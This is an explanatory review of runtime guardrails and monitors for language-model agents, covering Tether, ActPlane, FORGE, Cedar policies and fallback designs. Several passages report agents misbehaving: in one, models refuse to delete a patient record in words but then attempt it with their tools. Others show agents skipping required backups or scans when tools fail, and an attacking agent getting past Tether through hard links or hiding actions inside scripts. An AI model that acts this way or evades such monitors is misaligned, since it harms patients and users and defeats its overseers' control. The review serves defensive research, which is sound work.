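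Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, where attackers plant instructions in requests, tool results or memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. A simpler defence, which asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack, but agents completed 40.2% of their tasks under it, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. VeriGuard also had higher average task success with the three other models.

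These results provide little evidence about the value of the proof, because when VeriGuard's components were added one at a time, attacks fell to zero before formal verification was added. The response to a violation made a larger visible difference. Ending the whole task stopped every attack but left every task unfinished. Blocking only the offending action raised task success to 38.1%. Asking the agent for a new plan raised it to 62.1%, but let 11.9% of attacks succeed. The best combination asked for a new plan and halted the suspicious tool call, which gave the 63.3% task success with no successful attacks.

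### What the vendors claim

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a package that intercepts agents' actions and checks them against rules written in Rego, Cedar or a simpler format. Microsoft claims it is the first toolkit to address all ten risks on a list from OWASP, a software-security organisation, with "deterministic, sub-millisecond policy enforcement". Microsoft says the delay is below 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. That speed is plausible for simple rules, but the announcement reports no experiment on how many attacks the toolkit stops or how many tasks agents still complete.

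Not all of the toolkit's defences are rules that people can read and check, either. For example, Microsoft lists a classifier, which judges the intent of an action, as a defence against attempts to hijack an agent's goal.

The newer Agent Control Specification has a narrower aim. It standardises when a check happens, what information the engine receives and which verdicts it can return, so that a company can keep its rules when it changes agent frameworks. The engine keeps no history between checks, so the surrounding software must supply any that is relevant. The record-keeping is therefore part of the trusted base, because the engine can't properly apply a rule about confidential files if the software hasn't recorded that the agent read one.

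In its documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS promises "strong security guarantees" and a lower risk that someone can bypass the rules by manipulating the agent. The design supports a limited version of this claim, because the gateway refuses a forbidden call even if an attacker has persuaded the model to make it. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the rules, false facts in the request or actions that don't go through the gateway.

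Some AgentCore rules now depend on classifiers too. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how a classifier gives a request a score between 0 and 1, which the policy compares with a threshold. The comparison is exact, but a harmful request can still pass if an attacker gets it a low risk score. *Policy-as-Prompt* goes further by turning design documents into prompts for classifiers. It links each rule to its source and keeps a log for auditors, but a model rather than a rule engine judges the request.

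### How many requirements a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked how much of agent safety can be expressed as fixed program logic. They call checks of this kind *symbolic guardrails*, which can be written as policy-as-code or as code inside the tools.

In a review of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents that use tools, 49 gave the agent no safety rules, and 19 gave only a general goal, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining unsafe. Together, these 68 make up 85% of the total. To pass one benchmark, agents must refuse to help forge a passport, although nothing in their instructions puts safety above the user's request. In another, a question about whether a sales lead is qualified counts as a privacy violation, but agents are expected to answer a nearly identical question, so no consistent rule could satisfy both tests.

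Only seven benchmarks stated clearly verifiable requirements. From these, Hong and colleagues selected $\tau^2$-Bench, which tests an airline's customer-service agent, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They added MedAgentBench, a medical-records benchmark with no safety policy, and had language models write one for it. They then classified each relevant requirement by hand.

Across the three policies, program logic could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Of these, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it, or displaying a fixed confirmation message. The other five, all from the medical policy, needed the program to track the order of calls or the flow of information. The medical policy also had the lowest enforceable share, 34 of 57.

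The requirements that programs could not enforce concerned an agent's tone, invented information, the order of a conversation or common-sense judgement. One barred the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule, but the rule would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

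The 74% applies only to policies already written with some precision. For the medical policy, Hong and colleagues asked a model for verifiable rules. An organisation that started with all its safety concerns, including the vague ones, might be able to enforce a much smaller share.

### The effect on task success

Blocking unsafe calls could have made agents less useful, but Hong and colleagues found no sign of this. The table compares agents on ordinary tasks with and without the guardrails, using the same basic set of tools:

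| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Task success without guardrails | Task success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau^2$-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| $\tau^2$-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails on, violations of these rules fell to zero because the guardrails rejected every call that broke one. The task results are more informative. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, but the two gains on the airline benchmark were not. That benchmark has only 50 tasks, so GPT-5's gain was a single extra success. On MedAgentBench, agents that had no guardrails and built their own web requests completed 64% of tasks, which is not significantly below 67%.

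After reading the records of the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that refusals helped because they came with explanations. The agent learned which rule it had broken and could try again instead of finishing with a wrong result. For 6 of the 16 airline tools, the version with guardrails also required extra information, such as the customer's identity. This requirement may have contributed by prompting the agent to look the information up.

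These results may not extend to general-purpose agents. Hong and colleagues found no verifiable rules that applied across tasks in any of the 55 benchmarks for such agents. The airline agent has a short list of tools, each with a known effect on one database. A coding agent with a command line can delete a file in many ways, including by writing a program that does it. The engine would receive that program as text, so enforcing a rule would require predicting what the program does when it runs.

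The clinic's agent starts out close to the airline agent, but becomes more like the coding agent once it runs its own scripts.

### Generating rules from prose

Hong and colleagues wrote guardrails by hand for only 23 of the 88 rules in their medical policy. Ten more were enforceable but needed medical knowledge the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Mondl and colleagues tried to automate the work by having a language model translate the same policy into Cedar. They used Cedar's tools to check each draft for invalid or contradictory rules, and another model to assess whether it matched the original text.

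They then replayed recorded runs from Hong and colleagues' experiment through the new Cedar rules. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to write to the medical records using web requests it built itself. The rules blocked 79 of 84 such runs when the agent used typed tools, and 85 of 86 when it also had the handwritten guardrails. In the tests with manipulative users, the rules blocked all 99 such runs.

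Mondl and colleagues measured how much the rules blocked, but not whether agents could still finish their work. A replay couldn't have shown this, because a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal. A single rule that forbade all writing would have scored 100% throughout, even though none of the ordinary tasks was designed to provoke a violation and the clinic buys an agent partly to write orders.

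The rules that fired most often show why the distinction matters:

- Two rules fired 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before writing, and the other requires the user to confirm the write. The counts match because both rules read the same yes-or-no flag. A live agent might have responded to the refusal by asking for confirmation, after which these rules would have let the order through.
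- A rule that fired 346 times forbids any further tool call after a tool error. If the harness counted a refusal as an error, this rule would prevent the retries that Hong and colleagues credit for better task success.
- A rule that fired 280 times rejects any request for a test or service with a stated priority other than "stat", meaning immediate. It would refuse a blood test marked as routine. The prose policy asks for nearly the opposite, since it allows urgent priority only when the user has asked for it.

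Mondl and colleagues also had a model copy restrictions from the code of Hong and colleagues' server, to make the comparison fair, and the priority rule came from that code rather than from the written policy. Of the 39 forbid rules in their appendix, 20 cite the code and 19 cite the written policy. They say that their rules cover substantially more of the policy than the handwritten ones, but they do not count how many of the 88 requirements their rules cover. For agents that built their own web requests, their block rate was lower than the violation rate that Hong and colleagues found (30.3% against 39.0% on ordinary tasks and 72.0% against 78.0% with manipulative users), although they describe it as consistently higher.

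The rule requiring an allergy check before a medication order fired only three times, but this count is hard to interpret. To apply the rule, Cedar reads a flag that other software sets when a user's earlier message matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked", "verified" or "none". A nurse who said she had verified a phone number might therefore satisfy the rule. Cedar's analysis doesn't cover the code that sets this flag. Cedar also keeps no history, so every rule about earlier events in a session depends on such code.

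Mondl and colleagues warn that rules can be too restrictive and that developers may respond by switching the protection off. But their own rules are too loose in one way. The base file permits every action, which reverses Cedar's default deny, and the other rules forbid particular cases. The confirmation and allergy rules list the tools they cover by name, so they would not apply to a tool that the clinic's agent wrote itself for sending orders.

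## Enforcement that tracks side effects and data flow

A rule that names tools works if each tool has a known effect. But many agents have a *shell*, a tool that runs any command or program on the computer. A policy engine cannot reliably predict what a script will do from its text, partly because the script can construct file names and web addresses as it runs.

Two identical commands can also send different data. Suppose the agent uploads `report.txt` when the file lists the clinic's opening hours, then uploads it again after copying patient names into it. A stateless engine such as Cedar receives the same request both times and returns the same decision. To allow the first upload and refuse the second, a monitor has to observe what commands do and record where data came from.

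### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control*, a method from the 1970s, attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on when the data moves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary access control, which allows or denies an agent's request for a resource. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains the two usual kinds of label. A *confidentiality* label records who may observe the data, and an *integrity* label records what sources influenced it. For example, a patient's record is confidential and trustworthy, while a stranger's web page is usually public and untrustworthy.

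Labels have an order, such as Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret, where ⊑ means "no more restricted than". When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the least restrictive label that covers both, written with the symbol ⊔. The two kinds of label combine separately, so mixing a patient's record with a web page gives

$$(\text{Sensitive}, \text{Trusted}) \sqcup (\text{Public}, \text{Untrusted}) = (\text{Sensitive}, \text{Untrusted}).$$

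The agent needs a label too, because a language model can mix anything it has read into anything it writes. In the scheme *SPA* (2026) outlines, this context label combines the labels of everything the model has read, and the system checks every tool call against it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the context label can quickly become too restrictive. Once the clinic's agent has read one patient record and one web page, everything it writes counts as both sensitive and untrusted.

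One remedy splits the work between a model that can call tools but never reads untrusted text and a second model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets the second model call tools too, but uses labels to limit which calls it can make after reading untrusted text. With policies enforced, its agent completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, a system with the stricter split.

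If labels spread only when data is copied, they don't cover information revealed by a program's choices. Suppose a script reads a patient's test result and uploads one of two public leaflets depending on the result. Neither leaflet came from the patient's record, but anyone who sees which one was uploaded learns the result. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this gap in FIDES, an earlier information-flow system for agents. Information can also travel through an agent's persistent memory, so *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes labeling memory entries as well.

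### Tether: run the command, then decide

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor for agents that work in a Linux terminal. The team comes from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. Tether handles each command in five steps:

1. *Trial run.* The command runs in a disposable file layer. It can read the real files, but its changes go to a scratch area. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
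2. *System-call tracing.* A program must ask the operating system to open a file or make a connection. Tether records these requests, called *system calls*, for the command and the processes it starts.
3. *Abstract actions.* Tether translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if the script wrote something unrelated.
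4. *Rules and labels.* The monitor checks each action against the rules and updates the labels after each action it allows.
5. *Commit or discard.* If the rules allow every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The proxy decides while the command is still running, and releases a request if the rules allow everything up to that point. So if a command makes a permitted upload and then a forbidden edit, Tether can discard the edit but cannot undo the upload.

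In the paper's main example, a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, starts with the label Sensitive, and a status report, `report.txt`, starts as Public. Only public files may go to an outside website. The agent issues three commands:

| Command | Abstract action | Verdict | Label of `report.txt` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` to the website | Upload | Allow | Public |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Copy | Allow | Sensitive |
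| Upload `report.txt` to the website | Upload | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, and `servers.csv` stays labeled Sensitive throughout. Tether allows the copy because it is harmless in itself, but the copy gives the report the inventory's label. If the agent had first copied the inventory through a chain of temporary files, each file would have received the label in turn, and the same rule would have stopped the upload.

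Data flow is harder to track when a monitor keeps a log of past events but no labels. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar from AWS, can forbid an upload that follows a particular copy, but each longer chain of copies needs another pattern. Covering chains of up to $k$ steps with $m$ copy-like actions requires $\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$ patterns. Three actions and four steps require 120 patterns, and a five-step chain would still get through. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after somebody read the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports.

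Tether distinguishes between copying a file and reading it into the model's context. The copy command doesn't show the inventory to the model, so the agent's own label stays Public. If the agent printed the inventory to its terminal, the agent's label would rise to Sensitive. The paper's fuller version of the upload rule checks the agent's label as well as the file's, so it would then refuse all uploads to that website, including harmless ones. But the user in the example wants the agent both to inspect the inventory and to upload harmless reports. The usual solution is an action that lets a trusted party lower a label. Tether's language could support one, but the tested policy doesn't include it.

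### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved seven properties of their 24-rule test policy. One is that if the agent's context starts without data labelled Secret, such data never enters it. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step. The proofs cover every sequence of abstract actions, however long.

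The proofs do not cover the translation from system calls to abstract actions, which the team could only test. If the tracer misses an action, a proof about the actions it reports gives no protection. In one test, an attacking agent tried to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as the team fixed the faults it exposed. One fault involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

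The trusted base therefore includes the translation step, as well as the Linux kernel, the tracer, the file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. Sistla and colleagues assume an attacker may fully control the agent and know every rule, but cannot alter the rules or the monitor. They also exclude attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox.

### What Tether blocked and what it left out

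The team replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In the ordinary runs, an agent did only its assigned task. In the adversarial ones, it also pursued a harmful side task. The comparison was Auto Mode in Claude Code, in which a language model reviews each command:

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: adversarial runs blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: ordinary runs blocked | LinuxArena: adversarial runs blocked | LinuxArena: ordinary runs blocked |
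|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden in scripts. On LinuxArena, though, the language model with Tether's policy missed only two attacks and raised a third as many false alarms as Tether did.

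In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent edited protected files when the task did not call for it, and in seven it contacted undeclared websites. A cautious administrator might want alerts for both. The other 17 came from broad searches that opened sensitive files, and a monitor that observes only system calls cannot detect whether the agent used their contents. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, even a 4.7% false-alarm rate produces about 47 false alarms for each attack.

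With all 344 attacks blocked, the formula for clean test records would put the miss rate below about 0.9% at 95% confidence. That bound requires fresh test cases, but the team had refined its policy by running drafts on benchmark recordings. Like Mondl and colleagues' replay, this one doesn't show how often agents would have finished their work under the rules.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The paper gives the excluded runs as percentages, without counts:

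- 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs would need a judgement about content. An agent that puts malicious code in a file it may edit breaks no rule about data flow.
- Another 36.3% and 71.5% used background processes or databases, whose internal workings Tether does not yet model. A stricter policy can intercept these runs by forbidding such operations altogether.

If these are shares of the same total, the perfect score applies to a little over a third of the first benchmark and about 6% of the second. Sistla and colleagues do not report how often the stricter policy raises false alarms, which would be a serious problem for any agent that routinely uses a database. They also left out runs that they could not replay in full or whose outside services they could not imitate.

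### The rules developers write for agents

Tether's rules took several rounds of drafting, and it is unclear who will write such rules for ordinary projects. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in 64 popular software repositories. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and classified 1,361 of them as policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on an action. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 statements.

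| What a program would have to check | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making a change |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| A single action | 29% | Never push code directly to the main branch |
| The history of several actions | 16% | Run all the tests before committing code |

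The last three rows make up the 83% of policies that concern observable system actions or file contents. Only 26.4% of these 1,127 policies were specific enough for a program to enforce as written. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "all the tests", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change.

Most of the specific policies concern file contents, which ActPlane does not inspect. It targets the 607 policies (45% of the total) that concern single actions or histories. The paper's percentages imply that only about 80 of these were ready to enforce as written. Policies about history are the hardest to enforce, because 95% of them depend on the project or the task.

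Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write the detailed rules, since it has already read the project. A coding agent translated all 607 policies into ActPlane's language for about three cents each, and every translation compiled. But compiling shows only that a rule is valid code, and many of the errors in later tests came from rules that were too narrow or too broad.

### Enforcement inside the kernel

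ActPlane checks rules inside the Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, a mechanism for running small programs in the kernel, to watch processes start, files change and network connections open. The checks cover the agent's child processes, so moving a forbidden command into a script does not hide it. Processes, files and network addresses carry labels, which accumulate as data moves.

A rule can have one of three effects. *Block* refuses an operation before it happens, *kill* ends the process after the operation, and *notify* only sends the agent a message. To enforce "run the tests before committing", a rule can end any attempt to commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit to a source file. Each rule includes a reason, which the agent receives when the rule applies.

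The ActPlane evaluation used 38 rules from the repositories, with five recorded runs for each. Two runs obeyed the rule, and the other three broke it directly, through a script or through a harmless-looking file. After each recording, a live agent could take up to five more steps. A language model then judged whether the agent had corrected a violation or, in an obedient run, had finished without wrongful interference.

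ActPlane reached the right outcome in 144 of 190 runs (75.8%), compared with 48.9% for the best of three existing approaches. Most of its advantage came from handling violations inside scripts and other files. But it missed or failed to correct 28 of 114 violations and wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 runs that followed the rules. After the rule-writing agent received evidence from the 28 failures, revised rules fixed 26 of them. The rules can therefore be repaired, but the test used the same cases that prompted the revision.

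The reasons attached to refusals mattered almost as much as the detection. Without them, the same engine detected 75.4% of violations, nearly as many as before, but agents corrected their behaviour after only 31.4% of those detections, compared with 97.7% when reasons were given.

In a second test, on 361 workplace tasks that called for something unsafe, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks where agents had behaved safely without it. A language model wrote the rules from each task's description before the agent started, which probably helped because the unsafe request was often visible in advance. The remaining failures included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents and changes in external services, which ActPlane's kernel checks did not cover.

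Kernel checks also add little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of typical agent work. Tether's tracing tool slowed its experiments noticeably, although Sistla and colleagues suggest faster replacements.

### Rules an agent can tighten but not loosen

Letting an agent write its own rules would be dangerous if it could also relax the rules that people gave it. ActPlane prevents this by giving each agent's processes a *policy domain*. A domain $D$ inherits every rule of the domain above it and may add its own:

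$$\text{policy}(D) = \text{policy}(\text{parent}(D)) + \text{local}(D).$$

When an agent submits a new rule, a checker in the kernel rejects it if it would remove or change an inherited rule. Some inherited rules forbid an action unless an approval label is present. The checker also rejects any new rule that would create such a label, because the agent could use it to get around the inherited rule.

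Rules loaded before the agent starts bind it, whether a person or another AI system wrote them. Rules that the agent adds later help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes, but they offer no protection against a compromised one, which could add none. The rules loaded before it started still hold if the agent is compromised, provided that the kernel and ActPlane's engine are intact.

An agent that changes itself can add rules of this kind without human review and still preserve every prohibition. Each new rule can only shrink the set of permitted actions, so an action forbidden on the first day is still forbidden after 10,000 additions. However, a new rule can stop the agent from doing something it is required to do. If the clinic's agent added a rule against contacting doctors outside office hours, it could no longer page a doctor about an urgent order then.

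Kernel enforcement also partly restores the assumption that people know in advance what the system can do. Nobody can list the scripts that the clinic's agent will write, but they must all use the same operating system to open files and make connections, so a rule about files or connections covers new scripts too. This coverage doesn't extend to rules that recognise a program by name. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could avoid a rule about Git by writing its own version of Git.

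### Following influence from one agent to another

Tether and ActPlane track data through a computer's files and processes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that instead tracks messages, tool calls and tool results, which may pass through several agents. FORGE records these events in a graph and links each event to any others it may have influenced. Before an agent acts, FORGE follows the links back to everything that may have contributed to the action.

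The rules are in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. A clinic could forbid outside emails that combine patient data with untrusted text like this:

```
Untrusted(e) :- WebPage(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).

Private(e) :- PatientRecord(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Private(d).

Deny(a) :- OutsideEmail(a), Untrusted(a), Private(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Suppose one agent reads a web page and a patient's record and writes a summary, and a second agent puts the summary in an email. The summary depends on both sources, so it is untrusted and private. The email depends on the summary, so it is also untrusted and private, and the last rule blocks it. The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so they can follow a chain of dependencies through any number of agents.

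The graph records which events could have influenced others as well as when they happened, so FORGE can disregard earlier events that had no possible influence on an action. If one agent reads a patient's record while another, which has received nothing from the first, emails a supplier, the record does not affect the verdict on the email. In a coding example, FORGE lets an agent publish code only if a security scan has passed since each edit, so a scan run before the edits doesn't count.

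Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE will stop any action its policy denies, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and receives facts that accurately describe events and their links. Evaluating the Datalog policy always produces a verdict, but when a rule uses a language model to judge a piece of text, the verdict is only as reliable as the model.

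### Security against usefulness

The multi-agent test used a system that investigates drug side effects. Its agents needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a drug database. In 15 trials without enforcement, they made 40 unauthorised requests. FORGE blocked every such request, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. The system answered correctly in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE, and the average time was 67 seconds with it and 59 without.

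On $\tau^2$-Bench, FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline customer service and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail, although one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE. The averages agree with Hong and colleagues' finding that explained refusals do not necessarily make agents less useful.

The cost was much higher on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hostile instructions. Each setup below also repeated the user's request to the agent after every batch of tool results:

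| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a language model | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with the label policy from FIDES | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with rules about each action's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The label policy refuses important actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context, which explains much of the drop in task success. The rules in the last row check whether the user requested the particular action and where its details came from. They permit nearly twice as many tasks with about the same security, but they still lower task success by 21 percentage points. The simple list of tools stopped most of the attacks and lowered task success by about half as much. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, so the balance between security and task success might differ for newer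 agents.

FORGE checks only the channels that its developers have connected to it. If the clinic's agent wrote a script that opened its own low-level connection to the pharmacy, FORGE could miss the order. ActPlane could detect the connection, but it doesn't inspect the contents, so it could not tell a safe dose from a dangerous one. To control both the connection and the dose, a clinic would have to block direct connections at the operating-system level and force every order through a tool that reports the dose.

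## Runtime assurance for language-model agents

A clinic can block a dangerous medication order if every order goes through a tool that reports the dose, but the patient may still need the medicine. In a Simplex system, a verified safe controller takes over when a command is rejected. A language-model agent using a computer has no obvious equivalent, because few digital actions are as dependably safe as braking is for a vehicle.

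### Translating the parts of Simplex

A rover's monitor can read the rover's state from distance sensors, but the state that matters for an agent is spread over files, databases, permissions and other people's actions, and the agent itself may not keep track of it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, describe an agent that calculated an average profit correctly and then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. They also asked seven models to delete a patient's record for fun. Four refused in words but then used their tools unsafely. In one of these runs, the agent read the database several times and then tried to run code that would remove the record.

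A monitor therefore has to judge an agent by its tool calls and keep its own record of what has happened. Yu and colleagues propose a supervisor that does both and can end the run. Their evidence is thin. The main comparison has only one deletion run per model, the models are no newer than GPT-4o's generation, and they tested the supervisor only by replaying logs.

Engineers can calculate a vehicle's safe states from its equations of motion, but no equation describes the safe states of a clinic's records. A monitor can instead check conditions that must hold before a particular action. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system that works this way. Before an upload, for example, ARGUS requires a scan for sensitive content and a valid authorisation. It ties the scan result to a fingerprint of the file's contents, so any later edit invalidates the result.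 The order of steps also matters, because a backup preserves the original file only if it is made before the file is changed.

Conditions like these are weaker than requiring the system to stay in a safe set, which Hobbs and colleagues define as containing only states from which the system can stay within the rules indefinitely. An agent can meet every condition so far and still reach a point where every possible next step is harmful.

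Monitors can also get less warning with language-model agents than with vehicles, because a vehicle approaches an obstacle gradually, while a single command can delete a database. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) contrasts runtime shields, which usually guard continuous or reactive controllers, with a gate on single changes to cloud infrastructure. However, unless something outside the computer has a deadline, a harness can often hold a command for a minute without harm, whereas a vehicle keeps moving while its monitor calculates.

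*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) requires the safety case to show that the fallback can keep the system within its safe set and that the switch to it happens early enough.

### Five fallbacks for a late medication order

Suppose a patient at the clinic has run out of her anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Her next dose is due this evening, and the pharmacy closes at 18:00. At 16:30 the agent cancels her old prescription and proposes a new one at a different strength. The monitor rejects the new prescription because the agent's copy of her medication list is a week old.

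| Fallback | What happens next | When it is itself unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The agent receives an error and may try again | No person learns that the patient has no medicine, or the agent finds an unchecked route to the pharmacy |
| Holding | The order waits for an up-to-date list | The pharmacy closes first, or the patient's condition changes while the order waits |
| Handing over to a person | A doctor decides | No doctor is free before 18:00, or a busy one approves the order without reading it |
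| Rollback | The harness restores the old prescription | The old strength was harmful to her |
| Halting | The agent stops all work | The patient has neither prescription, and other patients' orders stop too |

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) combines several of these. In its example, an agent looks after the power systems of electric vehicles. If a battery is likely to overheat, the agent is allowed to switch the vehicle to reduced power, because that command is reversible. If a check fails, the agent leaves the vehicle alone, explains why and passes the case to a person, which works only if someone is available in time.

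Nowaczyk also recommends *transactions*, in which a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. If the pharmacy's software treated the cancellation and the new order as one transaction, stopping the agent between them could not leave the patient without a prescription. For actions that cannot be reversed, he recommends a compensating action. Tether, for example, can discard a change to a file but not an upload. If the patient had already swallowed a tablet, the clinic could only phone her and arrange treatment.

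The right fallback therefore depends on the prescription. One for vitamins can wait overnight, but for the anticoagulant, the clinic needs a named doctor and a deadline after which an unanswered request goes to someone else.

### Refusals and detours

An agent may respond to a failed safety check by trying to bypass it. Ma and colleagues tested this on 12 kinds of task involving files, uploads and database queries. In the runs with faults, the tool that provided the main protection, such as a backup service or a scanner, failed the first three times the agent called it. Without a defence, Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36 tasks but kept the required protection in only 7.

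The researchers then added a gate that blocked any action whose conditions did not hold. Across the whole experiment, agents lost protection in 97 runs without the gate and in none of the 576 runs with it. A gate that covers every route should prevent all such losses, so the completion figures are more informative. When the gate only blocked actions, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks under faults. When it also gave trusted guidance on other ways to meet the conditions, the model finished 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, though Qwen Plus gained less. The agents had the same tools in every version, so the guidance explains the higher completion rates.

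ARGUS can also test a whole recovery plan on copies of the files before the agent carries it out. Approval of a plan lapses if the relevant state changes, and ARGUS checks each step again just before it takes effect. If a later step fails, ARGUS stops and reports which steps the agent has completed. Stopping prevents the unsafe step but can leave a job half done, as with the patient's two prescriptions.

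### Three layers joined by contracts

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need separate checks at three stages. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. Each layer has a *probabilistic contract*, which states what the layer assumes and how likely its guarantee is to hold.

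| Layer | When it checks | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | An authorised person made the request | The plan follows the instructions, policy and ethical rules | Ask for clarification or deny the request |
| Operational | Before and during execution, using sensor data | The user layer's guarantee holds | The robot acts only in conditions it is certified for | Restrict the plan, hand over to a person or move to a minimal-risk state |
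| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | The operational layer's guarantee holds | The robot avoids collisions and limits its force | Correct the command or stop safely |

If Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, the operational layer removes the room from the plan. If a resident steps into the corridor, the functional layer makes the robot wait. Each layer can also report problems to the one above, which may lead to a new plan.

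The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. The probability of that is

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU},$$

where $p_U$ is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, $p_{O|U}$ is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both of the others do. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is about 0.857, so roughly one task in seven would be unsafe. The layers guard against different dangers and do not back each other up, so the total can never exceed the smallest of the three factors.

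An assessor who knows only how often each layer fails overall (5%, 10% and 8% in the paper) can still conclude that the probability of safety is at least 0.77, however the failures overlap. In the worst case, no two layers fail on the same task, so 23% of tasks are unsafe.

The paper presents another of its formulas as a lower bound, but it is an upper bound. The formula starts from the 0.77 and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. If all three layers fail on one task, the formula subtracts that task three times and adds it back three times, which counts it as safe. In the paper's own example, the formula gives 0.830, which is higher than the value the paper calls exact, 0.826. A second formula that the paper also calls exact gives 0.857, so the example's inputs cannot all be true at once.

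Bensalem and colleagues present the bounds as a target for certification and leave several problems open:

- *Estimating the probabilities.* Standard methods assume independent observations, but each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones.
- *Shared models.* If one language model supports several layers, a single fault may affect them all.
- *Drift.* An ordinary contract promises nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. The researchers want guarantees that weaken gradually, but this requires a way to measure how far one behaviour is from another, which nobody has for plans written in language.
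- *Several agents.* No layer checks whether a message from another agent is trustworthy.

The framework also treats the language model as fixed. If the developer replaces the model, the contracts keep their structure, but assessors must estimate every probability again from new runs. The same applies when an agent's notes change its behaviour.

### Whether one layer could be enough

The argument for three layers is that each check can miss problems that arise later. A check of the plan can't reveal that Room 15 will be closed, and a check of the room can't reveal that a resident will step into the corridor. This is a good argument against checking only once. In the clinic, for example, an approval at 16:30 can't take account of an allergy that a nurse records at 17:15.

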